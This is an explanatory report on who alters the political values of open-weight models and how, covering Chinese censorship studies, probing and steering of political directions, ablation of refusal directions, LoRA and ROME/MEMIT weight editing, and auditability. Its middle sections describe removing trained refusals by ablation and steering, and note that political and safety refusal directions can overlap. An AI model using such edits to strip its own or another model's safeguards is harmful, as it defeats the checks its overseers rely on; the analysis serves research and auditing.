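# Who is changing the political values of open-weight AI models, and can the changes be checked?

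## What does it mean to change a model's values precisely and auditably?

An open-weight model is a language model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Some companies, research groups and hobbyists alter these models to change how they answer political and moral questions. Much of this work starts from Chinese models, which often refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer them in the government's terms.

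When the San Francisco company CTGT asked a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek about detention camps for Uyghurs, the model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. A new model, which CTGT had trained on the DeepSeek model's outputs, answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", as Albergotti reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026). It is more common to alter a copy of the published model by changing the numbers in it. The Israeli company Hirundo did this to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese conglomerate Alibaba, and described the work as "AI brain surgery" to CBS News in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

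A model's "values" here are the pattern in its answers to contested questions: which questions it refuses, which facts it leaves out, and whose description of events it treats as neutral. This definition applies whether or not a model holds convictions.

### Weights, and how a political line gets into them

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights or parameters. Text enters as word fragments. The model turns each fragment into a list of a few thousand numbers, multiplies that list by one table after another, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The model's position on Taiwan comes out of the same multiplications as its grammar and arithmetic, so there is no separate file where a programmer could look it up.

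Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment well. Most of the model's information about the world comes from this stage. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by showing it examples of good replies, rewarding the replies they prefer and training it to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

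A political line can enter a model at either stage. Fortune (2026) reported on a case study of Chinese censorship and AI in which researchers gave a model additional training on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. Before this training, the model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. Afterwards, it described China as democratic and cited the Communist Party's concept of "people's democracy". The researchers also compared Chinese and English answers from proprietary models, whose training they could not inspect. For Claude Sonnet, an American model, raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. So some state framing probably comes from the text a model learns from, without any developer deciding to put it there.

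A small change may be enough to remove a model's political framing if the model has learned the relevant facts and post-training merely stops it from stating them. But lifting that restriction won't supply facts that were missing from the pretraining text. The American company Lazarus AI, which retrains Qwen models, concedes this in the model card for *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*.

### Prompts, steering and changed weights

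The least invasive way to change a model's answers is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It does not change the model's weights. The prompt is text, so anyone with access to it can read it, and the next operator can delete it.

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Partway through the computation, software adds a fixed list of numbers to the signal, which pushes it in a direction associated with some trait. The stored weights stay the same, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get the steering.

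A change to the weights is in every copy of the file and stays active without any instruction. It is also the hardest of these changes to inspect, because it consists of millions or billions of small numerical differences that a reader can't interpret.

The developer's own restrictions can also be in different places. A hosted chatbot can have a filter that blocks an answer or wipes a conversation. People who download the model don't get that filter, but they do get any restrictions that were trained into the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer on Taiwan's sovereignty, cites 2025 tests by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek's R1 model showed censorship-like behaviour across languages and passed it on to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on its outputs. CTGT found that the censorship did not carry over to its own distilled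 model. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different models, and neither is enough to support a general rule about distillation. Albergotti notes that CTGT tested only one pairing and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

Modifiers (the people and organisations that alter a model someone else released) often avoid retraining all the weights. They train a LoRA adapter instead, a small add-on that stores the change in compressed form. Take one weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter consists of two thin matrices: *A*, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B*, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The altered matrix is

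*W′ = W + BA*

The two thin matrices together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the original matrix. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. *A* reduces the incoming signal to 16 numbers, and *B* computes a correction to the outgoing signal from those 16 numbers alone.

The 0.8% measures the size of the adapter, not the share of weights it changes. The product of *B* and *A* is a full 4,096 by 4,096 table in which practically every entry differs from zero, so merging the adapter into the model changes nearly every number in the original matrix. Modifiers usually attach adapters to many matrices at once.

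### When is a change precise?

People who modify models like to call their changes "precise" or something similar, but they rarely define the term. It can refer to any of three tests, and a change may pass one and fail another.

One test is whether the target behaviour changes, but the result depends heavily on what the modifier counts. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an account of over 100 prompts put to three Chinese chatbots, found that DeepSeek refused most often, while Qwen and Baidu's Ernie gave longer answers that were sometimes entirely misleading. Qwen dismissed reports of camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". Counting only refusals would make Qwen look freer than DeepSeek, and a modifier could remove every refusal without changing the state framing.

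Another test is whether the model's other behaviour stays the same. Scores in mathematics and coding cover part of this, but they do not show whether the altered model still refuses to help with a weapon, or whether its answers about Indian or British politics have drifted. CTGT's test used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention China, which is a useful design for this purpose. Lazarus AI warns that its own models may overcorrect toward "Western institutional framing", which would be a side effect of this kind. No list of questions is complete, so this test can reveal side effects but cannot rule them out.

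The last test is whether the change stays within identified weights. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing claims this in *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), where it writes that it "identified and removed the specific weights responsible" for political restrictions. If the original and altered files are both public, anyone can subtract one from the other to check whether they differ only in certain places. Testing whether the weights in those places were responsible for the restrictions takes an experiment. Confining the change narrows the search for side effects but doesn't rule them out, because every word the model produces runs through the same matrices, and changing a few numbers can have wide effects. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model slightly changes almost every weight, so it fails this test even when it does well on the other two.

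### When is it auditable?

An outsider's ability to check a change depends on what the modifier publishes. Four levels are worth distinguishing:

1. The modifier describes the method. Readers can judge whether it might work, but they have only the modifier's word that it did.
2. The modifier releases the altered weights. Anyone can put their own questions to the model and compare its weights with the original's.
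3. The modifier releases the training data and the code. For a political change the data matter most, because the sample answers spell out the new political line, and a reader can disagree with them one by one.
4. Outsiders have reproduced the result.

Paid access over the internet falls between the first two levels, since a customer can question the model but cannot compare weights. The model from Lazarus AI reaches the second level because its model card describes the training in stages and its weights can be downloaded.

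These levels measure how much an outsider can check, so a high level doesn't mean the change was done well. A modifier might publish everything about a crude change that damages the model. If a company makes a very exact change but publishes nothing, nobody outside it can confirm that the change is exact.

### Why Chinese models carry political restrictions

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In 2024, 238 services completed that filing.

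The duties also cover development, where companies must ensure that their training data are lawful, screen for illegal content, and retrain models that produce it. The CAC checks compliance, and after a 2025 campaign it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had improved their blocking of politically sensitive material.

The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. As written, they would allow a developer to publish an unrestricted model for foreigners. Few do, probably for commercial reasons. Developers often use the same weights for foreign downloads and for customers at home, and making a second version would cost money and risk trouble.

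The most careful measurement of how much difference the restrictions make comes from *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton. They wrote 145 questions on Chinese politics, taking the topics from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put the questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five others (three GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2), usually in 100 separate conversations per model.

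BaiChuan refused 60% of the Chinese-language questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

The accuracy results are less clear than the study's summary suggests. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, which is within the foreign range. In one error, a Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

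Pan and Xu's results count against some explanations for the gap other than regulation. If the cause were Chinese-language training text, the same model should behave quite differently in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If the cause were weaker engineering or different customers, the gap should also appear on harmless topics, but it shrank considerably on the 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the set that predates the Measures, refused least. That also fits the regulatory explanation, although ChatGLM's academic origins may account for it, and Pan and Xu say their design cannot establish cause.

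The other limitation is age, since three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and Qwen is missing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) fills part of this gap. It separates requests that only express a political opinion from requests for help with organising people. Chinese models refused the organising requests far more often, even when the activity was lawful and supported the government. They still refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone. The models do not seem to have mistaken such criticism for mobilisation, because in a separate test, the three that completed the task correctly classed it as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

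The restrictions can also affect questions that are hardly political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the reason was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### How many people use these models

Most developers get open models from Hugging Face, a hosting site, and its download counts are the usual measure of popularity. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models had passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

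Qwen is widely reported to have had 3 billion downloads, but sources disagree about what that figure covers. Fortune (2026) gave it as the total for the previous six months. According to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, it is a cumulative total across all platforms, including 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026. The second account is more specific and allows a comparison with other developers on the same site in the same year. Google's models had about 418 million Hugging Face downloads in 2026, and Meta's had 227 million.

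Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out that a download is a request for a file, and one automated system can make thousands. Traffic is a better measure of use. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to more than 45% by June 2026, CBS News reported. Airbnb's chief executive has said that its customer service chatbot relies heavily on Qwen.

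The number of altered models has grown as well. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to Stanford figures in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen by August 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, claims more than 300,000. Both counts include compressed copies and adaptations to particular tasks, and neither shows how many people altered Qwen to change its politics.

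## Where does a political leaning sit inside a model?

Researchers can find political leanings in a model's internal signals, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Finding a leaning there does not by itself identify the weights that produce it, which someone would need to know to change the leaning by editing only a few places in the model.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that several of these studies use, has 32. After each layer, the model represents each word fragment as a list of 4,096 numbers, which you can think of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through this space along which some trait varies. For example, Republican-sounding text might fall towards one end and Democratic-sounding text towards the other.

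### How to find a direction and test it

The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the trait.
2. Run each text through the model and record the signal *h* after a chosen layer, usually at the last fragment.
3. Fit a linear separator, called a probe. It has one coefficient for each of the 4,096 numbers, and a program chooses the coefficients so that the weighted sum comes out high for one set and low for the other. Scaled to length one, the list of coefficients is the direction *v*. A simpler option is to subtract the average signal of one set from the average signal of the other.
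4. Change the signal along *v* while the model writes, and see whether its answers shift.

There are two common ways to do the last step. Adding a multiple of the direction, *h′ = h + αv*, pushes the signal towards one end. Subtracting the component along the direction, *h′ = h − (h·v)v*, removes the signal, since *h′·v* is then zero. Researchers call this ablation.

The first three steps show only that someone can read the trait from the signals. This is a weak result, as Frank (2026) shows in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a preprint by an independent researcher. Frank recorded the signals of nine open-weight models on 24 questions that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched questions that are not. A probe separated the two sets perfectly in every model. But in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology.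 It still reached 100% accuracy when Frank shuffled the labels at random, because a probe can split 48 points in 4,096 dimensions in any way.

A fairer test trains the probe on five sensitive topics and tries it on the sixth. Shuffled labels then do no better than chance, while the true labels gave 92% to 100% accuracy at each model's best layer. So the models have a signal that these topics share, but that signal doesn't necessarily cause censorship. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has no known Chinese political restrictions, scored 98%. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also separated the topics well, yet it refused none of the political questions in English (Frank left Yi out of his main results because of problems with its data). Because a model can have a clear signal that a question is sensitive and still answer it, only the fourth step can show that a direction affects the answers.

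### Left and right in American politics

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for American political views in the attention heads of three open models. Attention heads are the components within each layer that carry information from earlier fragments of text to later ones. The researchers found that similar political perspectives lie close together in the heads' outputs. They measured perspective with a standard score of lawmakers' ideology, calculated from votes in Congress. They also shifted the models' political stance by changing the outputs of the relevant heads. Kim and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper as a talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

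Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tried a similar intervention outside English. They first gave seven models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, in 14 languages and with 11 prompt wordings. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. They then steered only Llama 3.1 8B, and only in five languages. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in the Findings of IJCNLP-AACL 2025.

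For the steering, they trained a probe on every attention head, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best head told the two apart 90% of the time. They then took the 256 most responsive heads, a quarter of all the heads in the model, and added to each one's output

*α · σ · v*

where *v* is the difference between the average liberal and the average conservative signal, scaled to length one, *σ* is the normal spread of the signals along *v*, and *α* is the strength. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings.

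This intervention is strong enough to make some answers unusable, though. The main result used a strength of *α* = 25, which means a push 25 times the normal spread. In English, one or two of the 62 answers became unusable on average. Pushing Turkish answers in the liberal direction made about 33 of the 62 unusable, compared with fewer than one before the push. The questionnaire also forces a choice among four options, so a shift on it may not carry over to what the model writes when a user asks an open question.

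*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), a preprint, gives a more exact location and tests free text. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe after every layer to predict the author's party. Tam scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet is rated more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then levelled off. At layer 18, which Tam chose for the intervention, it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets the probe had not seen.

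The simple difference between the two averages reached only 0.715 at the same layer, so "the partisan direction" depends on how a researcher computes it. The direction that best separates texts also may not be the best one for steering. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the difference of averages partly because earlier work had found that it steered models better than the probe's coefficients.

Tam then pushed the signal at layer 18 left or right by 15% to 30% of its length while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. This reversed the political stance of some completions. The model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" when pushed left, but when pushed right it called the plan a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the phrase to a real congressman, in a quotation Tam could not trace. The model repeatedly made up quotations from real politicians and doctors.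 An edit that changes a model's politics but also produces false attributions fails the test of leaving its other behaviour unchanged.

Tam gives examples of these results but doesn't report how many of the 150 completions shifted as intended. Some of the examples don't fit the paper's conclusion that partisan bias "can be precisely located and steered". On repealing Obamacare, the left and right pushes both produced opposition to repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the rightward push produced an argument that a 13-member court would be constitutional, while the leftward push produced a warning against expansion. Removing the direction did not make the model neutral either, as its completion about Medicare for All then called the plan "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy".

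Tam offers several explanations for the leftover slant. One is that partisanship takes up more than one dimension, which the same study partly supports. When Tam broke the signals at layer 18 into narrower features, the partisan direction combined several themes, including voting rights on the Democratic side and hostility to the tax authority and immigration policy on the Republican side. In the peer-reviewed paper *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues make the related point that a single political axis can mix up distinct concepts. Someone who moves a model along such an axis to change its answers on taxes may also change its answers on voting or immigration.

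A direction's meaning can also change with the prompt. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) measured where 9,493 common English words fall on a liberal–conservative axis and on a good–bad axis inside Llama 3.1 8B. With no system prompt, the two positions were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.75. When it told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, words nearer the conservative end were nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.79. Seven other models changed in very similar ways.

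The operator who later deploys an altered open-weight model writes its system prompt. A modifier may therefore find a direction under an empty prompt, check the effects there, and release a model that behaves differently once a customer gives it a role. Personas can also make checks unreliable. Kozlowski and colleagues trained detectors for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements while the model had no persona. Once the model had one, the detectors gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements.

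### Recognising a forbidden topic and acting on it

For Chinese models, the target is usually narrower, the restriction itself. Frank proposes that the restriction works in three stages. The model detects that the topic is sensitive, selects how to respond in a learned step he calls routing, and then generates the refusal, official line or plain answer. He found that interventions worked best at about 40% to 65% of the model's depth, after the sensitivity signal had formed. This fits the idea that detection comes before routing, but Frank presents it as an observation about depth rather than a discovered mechanism. His results can't be used to locate the stages within a model because his layer counts are inconsistent. He lists Qwen3.5-9B as having 16 layers but reports its best probe result at layer 24.

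To test whether the signal causes the censorship, Frank tried to remove it from four models: Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu, a small distilled version of DeepSeek's R1, and Phi-4-mini. His formula adds a strength to the ordinary ablation:

*h′ = h − α(h·v)v*

Setting *α* = 1 removes the component along *v* exactly. Higher values reverse it, because the remaining component is (1 − *α*) times the original. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at *α* = 2, where the component is reversed but the same size as the original. They disappeared at *α* = 8, where the reversed component is seven times the original size. At *α* = 20, the text began to lose coherence. A strong push away from "sensitive" therefore ended the refusals, and calling it removal understates the intervention.

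The push also damaged Qwen3-8B's answers. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave a wrong date. 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that in this model the sensitivity signal is entangled with the facts about the topic. The strength of the push could also be part of the cause, although pushing against the model's safety-refusal direction produced no wrong events.

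Frank reports that the other three models gave accurate factual answers after the intervention, but his figures show a much smaller improvement. Human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 after it. Counting partly factual answers, the number rose from 20 to 24. Pushing along the safety direction instead of the political one raised it to 25, so on this measure the political direction did no better than one found for a different purpose.

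The directions also generalised poorly. A direction that Frank computed from Tiananmen questions cut refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero, but a single direction computed from eight topics lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%. A direction from Qwen3-8B had no real effect in GLM-4-9B. Anyone modifying models this way would therefore have to find a new direction for every model, and perhaps for every topic.

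One of Frank's results is more encouraging for modifiers who want to lift political restrictions but keep refusals of dangerous requests. He compared the political and safety directions in five models. In four, they were almost perpendicular, so moving the signal along one barely moves it along the other. In GLM-4-9B, they nearly coincided in the early layers when he used one set of political questions (a cosine of 0.93, where 1 means identical), but not when he used a broader set (0.16). The modifier's choice of questions may therefore affect whether an edit weakens GLM's safety refusals.

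Deleting a refusal direction can help only if the model refuses to answer. The two Qwen3.5 models that Frank tested refused none of 16 Chinese-language questions, yet a judge model gave their answers the highest possible score for following the party's line.

*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) found that skipped reasoning is a marker of censorship, and one that is easier to observe than a political tone. The paper studied three small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The models skipped the reasoning 60% to 75% of the time on 1,455 prompts that other researchers had collected as objectionable to the Chinese Communist Party, but only 2% to 5% of the time on prompts asking for harmful help. The 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning without using any refusal phrase on about 44% of the sensitive prompts,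 and its answers in such cases often followed the government's position.

The model either begins to reason or does not, so Cyberey and Evans could compute a direction for this behaviour without judging what any answer said. They then steered the 7-billion-parameter model along it. In their example about Taiwan, the unaltered model skipped its reasoning and upheld the One-China principle. With moderate steering, it reasoned and called the matter complex. With stronger steering, it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. They show the political effect through examples like this and give no success rate. But the example raises a difficulty for anyone who claims only to remove censorship, because they have to choose how strongly to steer, and that choice determines the political answer.

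### Do political leanings come from pretraining or post-training?

Developers often publish a base model, which has only been pretrained, alongside the chat model they post-trained from it. Comparing the two shows what post-training changed. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs from seven developers, three Western and four Chinese. They wrote 79 short accounts of a dispute between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and filled in different country names. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers also swapped the order of the countries, and they dropped accounts where the two questions gave inconsistent results, which left 31.

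The preference scores are in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The base model of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not distinguishable from neutral, while the chat model scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1. Telling the chat model to be neutral reduced the preference, but much of it remained. Qwen also ranked invented countries in a similar pattern, with the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" at the top and the English-sounding "Bretherland" at the bottom, so the preference did not come only from facts the chat model had learned about China.

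Qwen is by far the clearest case. The chat models from Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI ended near neutral or slightly against China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China. In six of the seven pairs, the shift was in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, but a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight (*p* = 0.125).

The study's title overstates these results. A base model is not trained to answer questions and may have a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal, a possibility Bladon and Bent acknowledge they cannot rule out. The size of the effect also depends on the format. When the researchers let the Qwen chat model write an explanation before choosing, it picked China and the other country about equally often, and the underlying log-odds fell to +0.84. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang,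 the topics most modifiers focus on. Since developers publish little about post-training, the study cannot identify which part of it caused the shift, or whether Alibaba intended it.

Separate evidence from the US suggests that post-training also affects a model's political leaning. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that base models leaned conservative on US opinion questions and that models trained on human ratings leaned further left.

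Other experiments suggest that a model's leaning comes from pretraining. Feng and colleagues (2023), whom Bladon and Bent themselves cite, traced models' political bias to the slant of their training texts. The experiment with 64,000 state-scripted texts, described earlier, also shows that training on such material can change a model's account of China. Kozlowski and colleagues trained much simpler language models on either liberal or conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between those two sets of models resembled the differences between a large model's liberal and conservative personas, with an average correlation of 0.64. This suggests that large models learn partisan patterns of association from ordinary text, but it doesn't show that pretraining determines which pattern a model uses when nobody asks for one.

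These findings are compatible. Pretraining probably supplies the facts and several competing descriptions of them, and post-training makes one of those descriptions the default. Each stage's contribution probably differs between a refusal to discuss Tiananmen and a general tendency to side with China.

If post-training causes the behaviour, then the cause lies somewhere in the difference between the base model's weights and the chat model's. That narrows the search and gives some support to those who think a light edit is enough, such as Nous Research, an American developer that calls the bias in Chinese models shallow. But post-training can adjust weights throughout a model, so the cause may still be spread out, and Qwen's preference for China was about as strong in disputes over airspace and trade as in more politically charged ones. A modifier could also avoid the search by redoing the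 post-training from the base model, but this is a much bigger change than a light edit, and it replaces the original developer's political choices with the modifier's own.

If the leaning comes from pretraining, there may be no small change to undo. An edit could still counteract the leaning, as Tam's steering does, but the associations behind the leaning would remain in the weights and could resurface under another prompt. On the present evidence, a small edit is most likely to remove a trained refusal on one topic and unlikely to remove a model's general sympathy for a country or party.

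## How can weights be edited without retraining the model?

Some methods compute a change to a model's weights directly, so a modifier doesn't have to train the model on a large set of examples. They all end with the same operation,

*W′ = W + ΔW*

where *W* is a weight matrix in the original model and *ΔW* is the change. Fact editing computes *ΔW* from a single new association. Projection removes a direction from everything the matrix produces. Weight arithmetic uses the difference between two fine-tuned copies of the model. Unlearning trains the model to make certain text less likely, so it fits the description "without retraining" only loosely.

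Researchers developed these methods mostly on facts, toxic language and social stereotypes, so judging how well they would work on a political line requires some inference.

### Replacing a fact

Fact editing changes the second of two matrices in an MLP, a small network that each layer of a language model has besides its attention heads. The MLP processes the signal for one word fragment at a time. It multiplies the signal by the first matrix to get a long list of activations, then multiplies that list by the second matrix to get an output, which the layer adds to the signal.

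The evidence for editing there comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who studied where GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they first ran each sentence normally. Then they added random noise to the subject's name, such as "Space Needle", so that the model usually failed to give the right answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal signal to its value from the first run, to measure how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

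Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the signal in one middle layer, at the last fragment of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table. The name produces a list of activations (the key *k*), which the second matrix turns into a value *v* that carries facts about the named thing.

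Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes a new entry into this table. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the name through the model after about 50 short random texts and average the activations. This gives the key *k\**.
2. Search for an output *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a ...", so that the tower remains a tower.
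3. Insert the pair into the matrix with a formula.

The formula is

*W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ*, with *Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

*C* is a table of how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. You can check the formula by multiplying *W′* by *k\**. The denominator cancels, leaving *Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*)*, which equals *v\**. For any other key *k*, the output changes by *Λ* times the number *(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk*. Including *C* minimizes the total disturbance to existing entries.

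The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, equivalent to a LoRA adapter of rank 1. It alters nearly every number in one matrix but no other matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the regular form of the change can help an outsider find the edited layer.

The second step is a small optimisation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different model design, describes it as gradient descent, the procedure developers also use for training. Here it adjusts one vector, and the weights do not change until the last step.

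On 10,000 test questions, ROME got GPT-2 XL to give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so producing the target answer is easy. A constrained form of fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, produced the new answer for 92.3% of the test questions but only 47.2% of reworded ones. Meng and colleagues argue for ROME on the grounds that the new fact carries over to other wordings while facts about other subjects stay the same.

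### Many edits at once

The same group's successor method, MEMIT, inserts many facts in one calculation and spreads the change over several layers. For each layer it computes

*ΔW = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹*

The columns of *K* are the keys of the new facts, and *R* is the gap between the values the modifier wants and those the matrix currently produces. *C₀* is the table of ordinary keys multiplied by a number *λ*. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), *λ* controls how strongly the model keeps old associations relative to new ones, so the modifier must choose how to balance them.

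*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT and reported that it could handle 100 times more edits than other approaches. The paper also found that the edits work in only one direction. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits because the key comes from the name the sentence is about.

Repeated editing damages a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits one after another to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that the edits increasingly affected other stored facts. The model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, but it got worse with MEMIT too.

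Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested newer methods in *Editing as Unlearning*. They edited Meta's Llama 2 7B to answer 40 factual questions with some form of "I don't know", then measured how closely its answers to other questions matched the correct ones. Before editing, the model scored 0.82 out of 1. On the facts it was supposed to keep, it scored 0.04 after editing with ROME and 0.01 after MEMIT, so both had effectively broken it. With AlphaEdit, a later variant designed to confine the change to directions that existing knowledge does not use, the model scored 0.69 on those facts, and its score on the 40 targeted facts fell to 0.08.

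AlphaEdit did worse on facts that Llama 2 had learned in recent fine-tuning. When the researchers targeted 20 questions about invented contracts, the score on the other contract questions fell from 1.0 to 0.25. This result is relevant to political edits because many restrictions also come from later training, although a learned refusal differs from a learned fact about a contract. Li and colleagues also found that ROME and MEMIT worked much better when they merged several questions into one edit with a shared refusal. Someone modifying a model could presumably use the same procedure to add a political restriction by making the model answer "I don't know."

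Anyone with some programming experience can try these methods. Li and colleagues ran all their edits through EasyEdit, an open toolkit from a research group at Zhejiang University. Its successor, *EasyEdit2* (2025), focuses on activation steering and takes only a few lines of code to use. Its demonstrations include changing a model's sentiment and personality, and its developers warn about malicious use.

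### Why changing a fact does not change an outlook

ROME requires a subject and a target answer, but a political outlook has no single subject. It appears in how a model describes people and events that no editor listed, and in which reasons it treats as good.

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* They collected 2,178 recorded positions of 261 American public figures, such as Donald Trump's opposition to higher taxes on the wealthy, and tried to reverse them one at a time in two small open models. These positions are facts about public figures, not the model's own leanings. But models usually support them with evidence, as they do their answers to other political questions, so the test shows whether an edit also changes that evidence.

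Models edited with ROME mostly didn't support their new positions with proper evidence. Cao and colleagues had a judge model score each answer 0 if it failed to state the new position, 1 if it stated the position without proper supporting evidence, and 2 if the evidence supported it. ROME averaged 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B and 1.30 on Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. After an edit, Mistral 7B said that Kamala Harris supported an absolute right to gun ownership, then called this "a bit misleading" and described her support for gun control.

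The edit had even less effect when the test was reworded. Llama chose the new position in 94.5% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 33% when it had to analyse the evidence before choosing. Someone who edited a model this way and reported only the first figure would greatly overstate the change.

The edit also spread to other statements about the same person. On questions about the figure's other positions, which should have stayed the same, Llama's score fell from 1.73 to 0.08. A score of 1 means the model states the right position without evidence, so after the edit it usually failed to state the position at all. On other politicians' views of the same issue, the score fell less, from 1.74 to 0.75. The smaller drop fits how ROME works, because it derives the key from the person's name. LoRA fine-tuning did worse on both measures, scoring 0.04 and 0.01, so using it instead of a direct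 edit would not have solved the problem.

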